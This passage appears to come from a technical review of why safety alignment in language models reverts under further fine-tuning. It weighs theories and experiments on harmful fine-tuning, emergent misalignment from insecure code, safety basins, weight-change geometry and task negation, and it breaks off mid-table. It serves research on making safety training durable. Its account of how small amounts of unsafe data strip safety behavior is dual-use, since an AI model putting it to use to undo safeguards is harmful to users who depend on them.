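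The main theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a smaller one $D_2$ (alignment) and a very small addition $D_3$ (the perturbation). Write $k$ for $|D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l$ for $|D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$. Then, for large $k$ and small $l$,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

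where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little extra data changes the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

A case with two possible answers shows where the factor comes from. Suppose harmful requests are refused 30 percent of the time in the pretraining data, always in the alignment data, and never in the added data. As $l$ grows from zero, the loss on the alignment data rises at a rate of $1/(k+1)$, while the loss on the pretraining data falls at a rate of $1/[k(k+1)]$, which is smaller by a factor of exactly $k$. The pretraining loss changes more slowly because the mixture is almost entirely pretraining data. The model therefore already fits that data almost as well as possible, and the slope of the loss is close to zero near its minimum.

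The factor of $k$ is better supported than the direction of the change. Ji and colleagues conclude that the perturbation worsens the fit to both datasets, but in their theorem both values of $\gamma$ rise, and by their printed definition a higher $\gamma$ means better compression. The proof also assumes that the three datasets are independent of one another. Under that assumption, the extra data slightly improve the fit to the alignment data, because they add probability to answers that had little after pretraining. For the large dataset, the proof drops a term as big as the one it keeps, and restoring it reverses the sign of the effect. The factor of $k$ remains after these corrections. But safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts are not independent, so the two-answer case is a better guide to them than the theorem's assumptions.

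A bigger difficulty is that the theorem describes one model trained on both datasets at once, while developers pretrain first and align afterwards. With $k = 1{,}000$, alignment data barely changes the joint model in the two-answer case, which refuses 30.07 percent of the time, against 30 percent for pretraining alone. For a joint model to refuse 98 percent of the time, the alignment data would have to be about 34 times as large as the pretraining data. One could argue that only the pretraining text relevant to such requests should count, and there may be little of it, but then $k$ is no longer the ratio between the two datasets, and nobody knows how large it is.

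The result of gradient descent can depend on the order of the data, unlike a simple tally of answers. During fine-tuning, the gradient comes from the new data alone, so the pretraining data can influence training only through what they left in the weights. The theorem explains why a mixture would favor its largest component, but it doesn't specify what pretraining leaves in the weights. The claim that a sequentially trained model behaves like such a mixture is a conjecture, which the paper supports with fine-tuning experiments.

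The paper compares the result to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one stretches less. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness, and the change in the divergence between the model's distribution and each dataset's plays the part of stretch, so the product of the two is the same for both datasets:

$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{model}} \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

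The spring analogy helps readers remember which fit changes more, but it misleads about how trained behavior falls back. A stretched spring snaps back when released, whereas an aligned model does not change without further training.

### Rebound and driving forces

Huang and colleagues drop the mixture and analyze how a single SFT step changes the current model. Their alignment score $S$ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. For one prompt and one-token answers, $S$ is the total probability of the aligned tokens.

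Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over answers. Let $a$ be the same distribution restricted to aligned answers and rescaled to sum to 1, and let $b$ be its counterpart for all other answers, so that $\pi = S a + (1-S) b$. A small change $\Delta z$ in the logits then changes the score by

$$\Delta S \approx S(1-S)\,(a-b)^\top \Delta z.$$

The term $(a-b)^\top \Delta z$ is the average rise in the logits of aligned answers minus the average rise in the logits of non-aligned answers. The factor $S(1-S)$ is the probability of an aligned answer times the probability of a non-aligned one. It is the same $p(1-p)$ that appears in the discussion of bounded scores.

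In SFT on data with distribution $q$, the logits change by $\eta K(q-\pi)$. The matrix $K$ from the one-step equation, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, carries a push on one logit over to the others. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(a-b)^\top K q}_{\text{driving force}}\; \underbrace{-\,(a-b)^\top K \pi}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

The driving force depends on whether the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current distribution and the kernel, not on the training data.

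If $K$ is the identity matrix, each push moves only its own logit, and the rebound force becomes

$$-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2.$$

The sum of squared probabilities is 1 when one answer has all the probability and 0.1 when ten answers share it equally, so it measures how narrow a distribution is. The table compares two versions of a model that refuses 90 percent of the time and has ten equally likely compliant answers. One version always refuses in the same words, and the other has ten equally likely refusals. Each version trains for one step, with $\eta = 0.1$, on data that match either its own refusals or its own compliant answers.

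| Refusals | Rebound force | Driving force (safe data, unsafe data) | Change in refusal rate, in points (safe data, unsafe data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | −0.89 | +1.0, −0.1 | +0.10, −0.89 |
| Ten phrases | −0.08 | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.02, −0.16 |

In both rows, the step toward compliance is nine times as large as the step toward refusal, which matches the model's 9-to-1 odds of refusing. The narrow model falls more than five times as fast as the varied one, which is why Huang and colleagues recommend diverse alignment data. For a model that complies 90 percent of the time, the step toward refusal is the larger one, so unsafe behavior should be just as unstable as safe behavior.

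The word "force" is slightly misleading here, because the two forces are parts of one prediction error and neither acts without the other. If the training data match the model's own distribution, so that $q = \pi$, they cancel exactly and the model does not change. The rebound force also carries no information about pretraining. With the identity kernel, it vanishes when $S\sum a_i^2$ equals $(1-S)\sum b_i^2$, which happens at a refusal rate of 9 percent for the one-phrase model and 50 percent for the ten-phrase model, whatever the rate was before alignment.

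Earlier training can still have an effect through $a$ and $b$. Training can change the wording of a model's refusals without changing how often it refuses, which leaves the score the same. Suppose two models both refuse 30 percent of the time and comply in ten equally likely ways. The first has ten equally likely refusals, while the second, because of earlier safety training, always refuses with the same phrase. If both now train on that phrase, the formula gives the second model a first step 5.5 times as large. Huang and colleagues call this faster relearning "rehearsal priming".

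For longer answers, the theory sums such terms over all token positions, weighting each by how likely the model is to reach that point. At each position, $S$ becomes the probability that the answer will turn out aligned given the words so far. The derivation is accurate only to first order in the learning rate. It also assumes a relatively stable kernel, meaning the pattern of influence between tokens and prompts stays about the same during fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland tested that assumption in short runs that trained all the weights of base models. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale, and they don't measure the two forces in large models because $K$, $a$ and $b$ have far too many dimensions. Their experiments instead check whether scores rise and fall in the predicted pattern, which other mechanisms could also produce.

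DPO is a problem for any explanation that relies on the rebound force alone. The starting probabilities cancel out of its first-token update, so the $-\pi$ term that creates the rebound force in SFT is absent. Yet Ji and colleagues also report rapid reversal under DPO, in tests on film-review sentiment. Something besides the $-\pi$ term must contribute there, perhaps through the kernel.

### A direction defined by training history

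*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) looks for traces of a model's training history in its activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. It hypothesizes that large early phases of training create a "dominant behavioral manifold", a region of similar behavior to which the model is strongly tied, and that later phases such as alignment move the model only a short way out of it. Any further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, would then move the model partway back toward that region.

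Because nobody observes the manifold directly, the paper uses a "witness" as a stand-in and defines a reversion direction, $v_{\text{rev}}$, that points back toward the witness. It measures the cosine between $v_{\text{rev}}$ and the drift in activations when an aligned model is fine-tuned on harmless data. In the main experiments the cosine was 0.429 after a single update, 0.647 by step 20 and 0.648 at step 100. The drift therefore turned toward the earlier state almost at once and then stayed at about the same angle to $v_{\text{rev}}$. A cosine of 0.65 means this one direction accounts for about 42 percent of the drift's squared length.

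All 24 measurements, taken across several runs and steps, exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions in activation space. That threshold is easy to exceed because, as with weight changes, random directions in a large space almost always have a cosine near zero. Many kinds of fine-tuning might shift a model's activations in the same direction for reasons unrelated to its history. Comparing models that behave the same now but have different histories would be a much stricter test.

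When training blocked movement along $v_{\text{rev}}$, the final cosine went from 0.648 to −0.211, and harmfulness dropped from 19.0 to 8.5 percent with little loss on the task the model was learning. This intervention is better evidence, and it shows that the direction does matter for safety, at least in this setup. But removing only that component would have left the cosine near zero. The blocked models drifted somewhat away from the earlier state, which could explain part of the benefit. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* does not present $v_{\text{rev}}$ as the only direction relevant to safety.

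There is evidence that other directions matter too. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues take the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of an unaligned one, and find that moving the weights at right angles to this difference quickly damages safety. Their direction lies in weight space and $v_{\text{rev}}$ in activation space, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model can lose safety either by returning to how it behaved before alignment or by moving into a state it was never in. Both can raise the rate of harmful answers, so a higher rate doesn't show which one happened.

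### Curvature

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on harmless material such as math problems can weaken safety even when the first update is at right angles to every direction to which the model's safe behavior is sensitive.

They assume that the starting weights $\theta^*$ are optimal for a given safety skill. For a small move $\Delta\theta$, the damage to that skill is then about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ records how strongly the model's answers respond to a move in each direction. The theory sets out three conditions, which together make up the "alignment instability condition":

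- Nearly all the sensitivity lies in a small subspace $M$.
- The gradient $g$ of the new task is almost at right angles to $M$.
- The curvature of the new task's loss turns the path toward $M$, with a strength of at least $\gamma$.

For training with very small steps over a time $t$,

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. The first term has almost no component in $M$, but $Hg$ can have a large one.

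An example with two weights shows how the training path bends. The weight $w$ affects only the new task, safety depends on $s$, both start at zero, and the task loss is $-w + 0.5\,ws$. At the start the gradient for $s$ is zero, so only $w$ moves. Once $w$ has grown, lowering $s$ also lowers the task loss, so $s$ drifts, reaching about $-0.25\,t^2$ after training time $t$. If the damage to safety is $50s^2$, it is about 0.0003 at $t = 0.1$, 0.005 at $t = 0.2$ and 0.08 at $t = 0.4$. The damage follows the fourth-power law because the drift grows with $t^2$ and the damage grows with the square of the drift, so each doubling of the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

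The law could explain why safety seems to hold for a while and then collapse. Reversing the sign of the task loss changes the sign of both $g$ and $H$, so the first term in the expansion changes sign but the product $Hg$ does not. In the example, gradient ascent moves $w$ in the opposite direction but still moves $s$ to $-0.25\,t^2$. Two opposite runs would then do the same damage to safety, so this drift is an example of the even part of an effect.

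The general proof has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage is a term proportional to $t^4$ minus an error of order $t^3$. The error is larger when $t$ is small, so the bound does not guarantee any damage in the early phase that the law is supposed to describe. The fourth power would be the right order if the model were completely insensitive to movement outside $M$ and $g$ were exactly orthogonal to $M$, although different contributions could still cancel. If the sensitivity or overlap is small but not zero, damage proportional to $t^2$ can dominate at first.

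The experiments test parts of the theory but not the law. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails and found that it was concentrated in a few directions, as predicted. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When all the weights were trainable, the overlap mostly separated the datasets that harmed safety from those that did not. With LoRA, the overlap showed no clear relation to harm. They did not trace damage over time, and they left out the curvature term because it takes a lot of computation.

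They also describe the degradation as unavoidable, but their own results include exceptions. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on math problems. Full fine-tuning on the same problems raised its score to 1.38, and training on the same data raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42. If the mechanism is real, its strength varies widely between models and methods.

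### Which earlier state does a model return to?

A hypothetical base model refuses 30 percent of harmful requests. Extensive safety training raises the rate to 95 percent, and a short run on unsafe answers then cuts it to 10 percent. If the model is next fine-tuned on harmless text unrelated to safety, elasticity implies that the rate will move back toward 30 percent, because pretraining supplied by far the most data. If models instead fall back to the state they were in just before the unsafe run, the rate should rise toward 95 percent.

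The other theories are less definite about where behavior falls back to. In the gravitational account, it falls back to the dominant early phase of training. This is probably pretraining, though safety training on a large enough scale might create a dominant region of its own. The rebound force has no fixed destination because it depends on how narrow the model's safe and unsafe answers currently are. The curvature theory has no destination either, since it predicts that a model will lose whatever skill it was optimized for, but not that it will recover an older one.

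Some findings suggest that a fine-tuned model can keep behavior from earlier fine-tuning as well as from pretraining. *Representational Inertia* (2026) shows that feeding internal representations from the model as it was before a round of fine-tuning, whether or not that was a raw pretrained model, into a middle layer of the fine-tuned model can reverse the trained behavior, even though the remaining fine-tuned layers still produce the answer. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape on harmful content, and concludes that safe behavior has moved to less influential parts of the weights rather than disappeared. Both results concern what remains available in a model. Neither demonstrates a pull toward earlier behavior, because someone has to deliberately supply the old representations or train for the old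 behavior.

Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that models trained in the undesirable direction first also return quickly, which fits the idea that any recent change is fragile. But both groups started with base models that had received at most light instruction training, so their pretrained and previous states were almost the same, and returning to one meant returning to the other. Huang and colleagues also tried reversing safety training with data unrelated to safety, and the safety rate fell again. That data came from Alpaca, a general instruction set they had used to train the same models just before the safety training, so this test doesn't separate a pull toward pretraining from a return to the previous stage either.

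## Measured angles and overlaps between safety-increasing and safety-removing weight changes

If unsafe fine-tuning simply returned a model to its weights before safety training, its weight change would be opposite to the one safety training made, and the cosine between the two would be −1. None of the published measurements described here is close to −1. However, none of these studies trained one model in both directions on the same prompts, so they are better evidence about whether unsafe training reverses the weight changes from earlier safety training than about whether opposite answers to the same prompts produce opposite weight changes.

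### Overlap between sets of directions

Ponkshe and colleagues compared weight changes in two Llama models and three Qwen models, each with 1 to 7 billion weights. They used training on math problems as a control because it has no obvious connection to safety.

| Weight change | Starting model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Base model | The developer's own alignment training |
| Safety | Base model | The safe-labeled part of BeaverTails |
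| Harmful | Aligned or safety-tuned model | 4,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails |
| Math | Aligned or safety-tuned model | 20,000 math problems |

A model's weights come in matrices, so a weight change does too. Singular value decomposition splits each of these matrices into simple patterns, ranked by size. Each pattern responds to one direction in a layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. Ponkshe and colleagues keep the largest patterns, as many as it takes to account for a chosen share of the matrix's squared length, and collect their output directions. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold these directions for two weight changes, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions each, the overlap is

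$$\frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}.$$

The numerator sums the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 1 if the smaller set lies within the space that the larger one spans, and 0 if the two sets are at right angles.

The harmful and math changes overlapped most in the aligned models, while the safety and math changes overlapped most in the safety-tuned models. The harmful change overlapped with the alignment or safety change more than chance would predict, but this overlap was never the largest of the three and was sometimes the smallest. A layer-by-layer comparison of the alignment, harmful and math changes gave the same result in every model, as did a repeat in which the smallest Llama model was trained for safety with DPO instead of SFT.

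This ranking is enough to rule out exact opposites, since they would score 1 and no other pair could score higher. (Ponkshe and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the alignment change to represent a return to the base model, but the overlap ignores sign, so this has no effect on the score.)

A high overlap would not have proved that the changes were opposites. Suppose two weight changes each consist of two equally large patterns and share one output direction, so that their overlap is 0.5. The cosine between the changes is −0.5 if the patterns that write to the shared direction are negatives of each other, +0.5 if they are identical, and 0 if they respond to unrelated inputs. A low overlap doesn't rule out strong opposition either. If the opposed pattern in each change is three times as large as the other, the cosine is −0.9, but the overlap is still 0.5 as long as the measure includes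 both patterns.

A second measurement agrees with the ranking. Ponkshe and colleagues calculated how much of the harmful change's squared length lay along the leading directions of the alignment or safety change. The share grew in proportion to the number of directions included, and random directions captured just as much. If the harmful change had been a reversed copy of the earlier change, the leading directions would have captured far more than random ones, because by definition they contain most of the earlier change. The math change was spread just as evenly.

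Differences between the runs make it harder to say why the math change had the highest overlaps. In the aligned models, the harmful and math runs shared a starting point, while the alignment change had a different one. That might explain why the harmful and math changes overlapped most. It can't explain why the math change overlapped with the safety change more than the harmful change did in the safety-tuned models, because the math and harmful runs shared a starting point there too. The math run was also five times as long, at about 625 steps against 125. A longer run may have clearer leading directions, with less noise from individual batches. And if its change needs more directions to reach the chosen share of squared length, its overlap with any other change rises by chance alone.

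The safety-tuned models are also a weak test because their behavior changed little. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 4.27. Safety tuning lowered this only to 3.54, and harmful training then raised it to 3.84. The developer's alignment lowered the same base model's score to 1.74, and harmful training then raised it to 3.41. The aligned models therefore provide better evidence, although the weight change from alignment also includes everything else the developer taught them.

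### The angle to the alignment change

In *AsFT*, Yang and colleagues subtracted the weights of the base version of Llama-2-7B from those of the chat version and called the result the alignment direction. They then fine-tuned the chat version on 10 to 500 harmful examples from each of four datasets and measured the cosine between the resulting weight changes and the alignment direction. The average cosine was 0.0006. Dataset averages ranged from 0.0001 for BeaverTails to 0.0009, and the number of examples made little difference.

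A chat model differs from its base model in many ways besides safety, but this alone is unlikely to explain why harmful training is almost at right angles to the alignment change. If safety accounted for only 1 percent of the alignment change's squared length, and harmful training reversed exactly that part and did nothing else, the cosine would be −0.1, about 160 times the measured size. Harmful training could also reverse the safety part while making much larger unrelated changes, which would bring the cosine closer to zero, but then reversal would be only a small part of what it does to the weights.

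Yang and colleagues' figure for random directions is far too high to support their stronger conclusion, that alignment gives the space a special structure in which harmful changes avoid the alignment direction. They report a cosine of 0.0085 between the alignment direction and random directions, more than ten times the figure for harmful changes. As calculated earlier, chance gives a cosine of about 0.00001 in a model of this size, and a typical value of 0.0085 would mean a space of only about 14,000 dimensions. The reported values also stayed between 0.00848 and 0.00849 across comparisons, whereas random directions should give values scattered on both sides of zero. Against the expected 0.00001, the harmful changes are slightly more aligned with the alignment direction than chance would predict, though the shared part is less than a millionth of their squared length.

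Fine-tuning on harmless data would be a better baseline. Yang and colleagues also trained on harmless data, but their published comparison gives cosines only for harmful and random changes. If the angle for harmless changes is just as close to 90 degrees, then a near-right angle is not specific to harmful fine-tuning.

### How far a model can move before safety fails

Yang and colleagues also moved the weights of three chat models along the alignment direction and along a harmful direction. The weights could move much further along the alignment direction before safety failed.

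| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.010 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.015 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.005 | 67 |

They call the resulting region, which is long in one direction and thin in the other, a "narrow safety basin". The name is adapted from earlier work by other researchers, who moved a model's weights in random directions and found that safety persisted up to a certain distance and then collapsed.

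The tolerated distance is a single absolute value for each direction, so it doesn't distinguish moving further along the alignment change from moving back along it. Moving back by the full length of the alignment change restores the base model, which lacks the safety training, so moving back can't be safe at every distance.

A weight change isn't dangerous just because it is at right angles to the alignment direction. A random change is almost exactly at right angles to it too, and models tolerate random changes fairly well. The harmful direction is dangerous because harmful training selected it from billions of perpendicular directions.

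Yang and colleagues' defense based on this idea worked in their tests. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction. When 10 percent of the training data was harmful, Llama-2 fine-tuned on news classification gave unsafe answers 17.6 percent of the time without the penalty and 4.0 percent with it. Penalizing the part along the alignment direction instead did not help. At first sight, this is good evidence that the alignment direction is special.

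A simpler explanation may be the scale of the projection. To save computation, Yang and colleagues describe replacing the exact projection onto the alignment change $d$ with $dd^\top/\|d\|_F$, which divides by the length of $d$, whereas a projection onto one vector would divide by the length squared. If $d$ has length $r$ spread evenly over 700 directions, about the effective rank they report, the approximation keeps only $r/700$ of any movement along those directions. A whole weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and entries of around 0.02 has a length of about 82, and the difference between two versions of it should be much shorter, so this fraction should be well below 0.12. The "perpendicular" penalty would then discourage almost all movement, except perhaps in a few dominant directions, and a model that barely moves keeps its safety. The alternative penalty would discourage almost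 nothing. A useful control would be to shrink the whole weight change by the same amount, regardless of direction.

### Can both findings hold?

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions of alignment changes are not specific to safety, while Yang and colleagues treat the alignment direction as an anchor for it. The measurements are compatible, because one group compares whole sets of directions and the other a single direction. A small example shows how far apart the two can be:

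$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

With $A$ as the alignment change and $H$ as the harmful one, the two changes use the same output directions, so their overlap is 1. Their cosine is still 0, because they match along one direction and are opposite along the other. A harmful change could therefore share many directions with the alignment change, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, and still be orthogonal to it overall, as Yang and colleagues found.

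The interpretations are harder to combine. In the test described earlier, Ponkshe and colleagues found that keeping only the part of a harmful change that lies along the alignment change's leading directions made Llama 2 7B more harmful than keeping the part along random directions. With a quarter of the directions kept, the harmfulness scores were 2.34 and 1.91, respectively. This is the opposite of what we would expect if staying close to the alignment change kept a model safe. They also trained models on a mixture of math problems and harmful examples, then removed the leading alignment directions from the weight change. This reduced both harmfulness and math skill. The alignment change seems to mark directions to which the model is sensitive in general, and whether moving along them is safe depends on the sign and combination of the moves.

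### Gradients for the same code under two framings

Other researchers have compared gradients at the start of training in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on code with security flaws starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, found that it largely disappeared when the prompts asked for the same flawed code for educational purposes. This reverses the usual setup for opposite training, because the answers stay the same and the apparent intent behind them changes.

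In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) computed gradients for individual examples from both datasets with respect to the weights of one attention projection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or negatively correlated. Giordani suggests that the two framings would send training along different and potentially opposing paths, but does not present this as proof that insecure code erodes alignment.

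The negative correlations may arise because Giordani subtracted the mean from the gradients before comparing them. Suppose the average gradient is (10, 1) for one dataset and (10, −1) for the other. Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either would move the model in nearly the same direction. The mean of the two is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. When two groups are the same size, subtracting their combined mean makes their averages exact opposites, however similar they were before. The analysis can show that the model distinguishes the framings, but not that training on them would move the weights in opposite directions, because training doesn't subtract the mean.

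*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) kept the shared part and found that it dominates. The study used a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and 195 pairs of answers to questions unrelated to the training data. Each pair had a misaligned answer and an aligned one of similar length. The margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Nadaf then took the first step of Adam, a common optimizer. This step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. The table gives the average cosine between various weight changes and the direction that raises the margin fastest.

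| Weight change | Cosine |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, educational framing | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on aligned chat answers | 0.0235 |
| Finished model, bad medical advice | 0.0028 |
| Finished model, risky financial advice | 0.0037 |
| Finished model, extreme sports advice | 0.0033 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

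Every first step on real text pushed the model toward the misaligned answers. The insecure framing pushed harder than the educational one in 69 percent of the 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the push they shared. Even a step toward aligned chat answers pushed the model toward the misaligned answers, and by more than a step toward insecure code did. This resembles the earlier three-answer example, where training toward refusing and training toward complying moved the model in broadly the same direction (cosine +0.42). Nadaf did not establish what the shared push is.

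How much text two runs share probably affects the balance. The answers in these experiments were identical, so one would expect similar gradients. Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt share much less text, so their gradients could differ far more.

### From the first step to the finished model

Nadaf also compared the margin increases predicted from the first step with the actual increases over 375 steps, and found a correlation of about 0.8 across questions. Most of the increase came early. On insecure code, the average margin had risen by 37.4 units of log-probability after 20 steps and by 39.5 after 375. With the educational framing it had risen by 34.5 and 35.0, so the two supposedly opposed datasets again had nearly the same effect. The first step for one dataset also predicted the results of training on the other almost as well as it predicted its own, which suggests that it mostly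 captures how easily each margin moves, whatever the training data.

The small difference between the framings did not carry over to behavior, where the order was, if anything, reversed. A judge model rated 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers as misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

The weight changes of the finished misaligned models in the table were also five to seven times less aligned with the margin direction than the first step on insecure code. Part of this gap could come from the data, because these models had trained on bad advice rather than code. A small cosine also doesn't imply a small effect, because the margin direction was computed at the starting weights and can change over a long run. Nadaf concludes that the first-step calculation describes the beginning of training, not where it ends up. For the same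 reason, exactly opposite gradients at the start would be weak evidence that two finished models differ from the original in opposite ways.

### A harmful direction defined by a minus sign

One defense simply assumes that the safe and harmful directions are opposites. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, use prompts that each come with a safe and a harmful answer, and define a contrastive loss:

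$$L_{\text{safe}} = L(W, D_{\text{safe}}) - L(W, D_{\text{harmful}})$$

Here $W$ denotes the weights, and the two terms are the ordinary losses on the safe and harmful answers. The safe update is $-\epsilon\nabla L_{\text{safe}}$ and the harmful update is $+\epsilon\nabla L_{\text{safe}}$, so their cosine is −1 by definition. Apart from differences in how the losses weight long answers, this is the same direction as the first DPO step, which reverses when the labels are swapped, as explained earlier.

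The definition gives opposite updates because both answers appear in each update. In the three-answer example with the +0.42 cosine, the SFT updates were (0.95, −0.05, −0.90) toward refusing and (−0.05, 0.95, −0.90) toward complying. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared push away from "other" and leaves (1, −1, 0) or (−1, 1, 0), depending on the order. These two results are exact opposites. Training on only the safe answers, or only the harmful ones, follows just one of the two terms and keeps the shared push.

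Defining the harmful direction with a minus sign also works only over short distances. Wu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.00002 and recompute the direction at every training step. At each step, they calculate how a small move in the harmful direction would change the loss on the task the model is learning, then adjust the model's internal activations so that the move would lower that loss less. They never permanently move the model in that direction. Over such a short distance, reversing the weight change nearly reverses the behavioral change too. Over thousands of steps, the two paths would no longer be opposites, for the same reason as in DPO with swapped labels.

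Because the direction has a sign, its cosine with another weight change shows whether the two point the same way or opposite ways, which the overlap measure can't show. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on ordinary instructions, the cosine between the useful direction and the harmful one was above 0.3 in many layers, so by definition the cosine with the safe direction was below −0.3 in those layers. This could happen without ordinary instructions teaching harm. If the safe answers are mostly refusals and the harmful ones comply, the contrast between them also separates declining from answering, and ordinary instruction data consist almost entirely of answers. Comparing refusals with helpful answers to harmless questions would show how much of the cosine comes from the difference between declining and answering.

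Averaged over three models, the defense lowered the share of unsafe answers after ordinary fine-tuning from 37.4 to 23.1 percent, so the local direction is useful in practice. Wu and colleagues then continued training a protected model with the sign of the activation adjustment flipped. Over ten passes through the data, its share of unsafe answers rose from below 24 to only 27.6 percent. Reversing the sign did not quickly undo the earlier training, even though the two directions are exact opposites at every step.

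### What a clean test would need

A clean test would start every run from the same model and use the same prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer of similar length and style. The optimizer, learning rate and number of steps would also be the same, and researchers would repeat the training in each direction with several random seeds. The seeds matter because without them nobody can tell what a given cosine means. Suppose each weight change has three parts:

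$$\tau_{\text{safe}} = c + o + n, \qquad \tau_{\text{unsafe}} = c - o + n'$$

Here $c$ is the part of the weight change common to both kinds of training, $o$ is the part that reverses, and $n$ and $n'$ are noise that varies by seed. If these parts are orthogonal and the weight changes are equally long, two runs trained toward the same answers have a cosine of $C + O$, where $C$ and $O$ are the fractions of squared length that belong to $c$ and $o$. Two runs trained toward opposite answers have a cosine of $C - O$, so half the difference between the two cosines is $O$, the fraction that reverses.

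If same-direction runs had a cosine of 0.6 and opposite runs a cosine of +0.1, the reversing share would be 25 percent, the common share 35 percent and noise the remaining 40 percent. The opposite runs would then partly oppose each other, which someone who saw only the +0.1 might miss. If same-direction runs instead had a cosine of only 0.1, a cosine of −0.1 between opposite runs would mean that the entire reproducible part of the weight change had reversed.

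Repeating the comparison at several points during training, with both SFT and DPO, would also test the prediction that the two weight changes stay closer to opposite under DPO with swapped labels than under SFT.

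## Experiments that flip a sign: gradient ascent and subtracted weight changes

To see how reversing the sign affects behavior, researchers can subtract a finished weight change from the starting weights. This gives an exactly opposite change, with a cosine of −1 to the original, without a second training run. They can also use gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of every update during training.

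Suppose a model scores 50 percent on a set of yes-or-no questions, which is chance, and fine-tuning raises its score to 90 percent. A model with the opposite behavior would score 10 percent, and to do that it would have to compute the right answers and give the wrong ones. A model that merely lacked the skill would stay at 50 percent. A damaged model might also score 50 percent, but it would fail at unrelated tasks too. In most of the experiments below, the model lacks the skill, has some damage, or both, and clear cases of opposite behavior are rare.

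### Subtracted weight changes

Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced negation, tested it on CLIP, a family of models that classify images by matching them with short texts. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eight tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs or car models, and then subtracted each weight change from the original weights. They used held-out data to choose how much of each change to subtract, so the subtracted change could be smaller or larger than the original. As a control, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test. The table gives percentages for the largest model.

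| Model | Eight target tasks | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Weight change subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random change of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the target tasks by 29 points, and subtracting the resulting weight changes from the original model lowered it by 46. Part of this difference arises because the original model had only 35 points left to gain. Random guessing would score about 5 percent on these tasks, so subtraction removed most of the skill. The opposite skill is hard to define, because a model that never recognizes a stop sign could still label it as any of 42 other signs.

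ImageNet accuracy fell by about the same amount in both directions, 2.9 points after fine-tuning and 2.6 after subtraction. This is an even effect, like the one on GPT-2's perplexity. The random change also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, but it barely affected the target tasks. The drop on ImageNet, the control, therefore seems to come from moving the weights that far in any direction, while the drop on the target tasks is specific to the direction.

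Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 percent. The subtraction described earlier also started from 4.8 percent, so it could lower the share by at most 4.8 points. A model that has lost its toxicity and one that has become unusually polite would both score close to zero, which makes it hard to distinguish absent from opposite behavior with this measure.

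Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, flipped the sign of a change in a model's outputs rather than its weights. They recorded how fine-tuning changed the similarity between a set of images and the class names, and reversed the sign of those changes. They then solved for an update to the last layer of a different model that would approximately produce the reversed changes.

| Strength of the edit | Loss on target task | Loss on CIFAR-100 | Loss on ImageNet |
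|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 23.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
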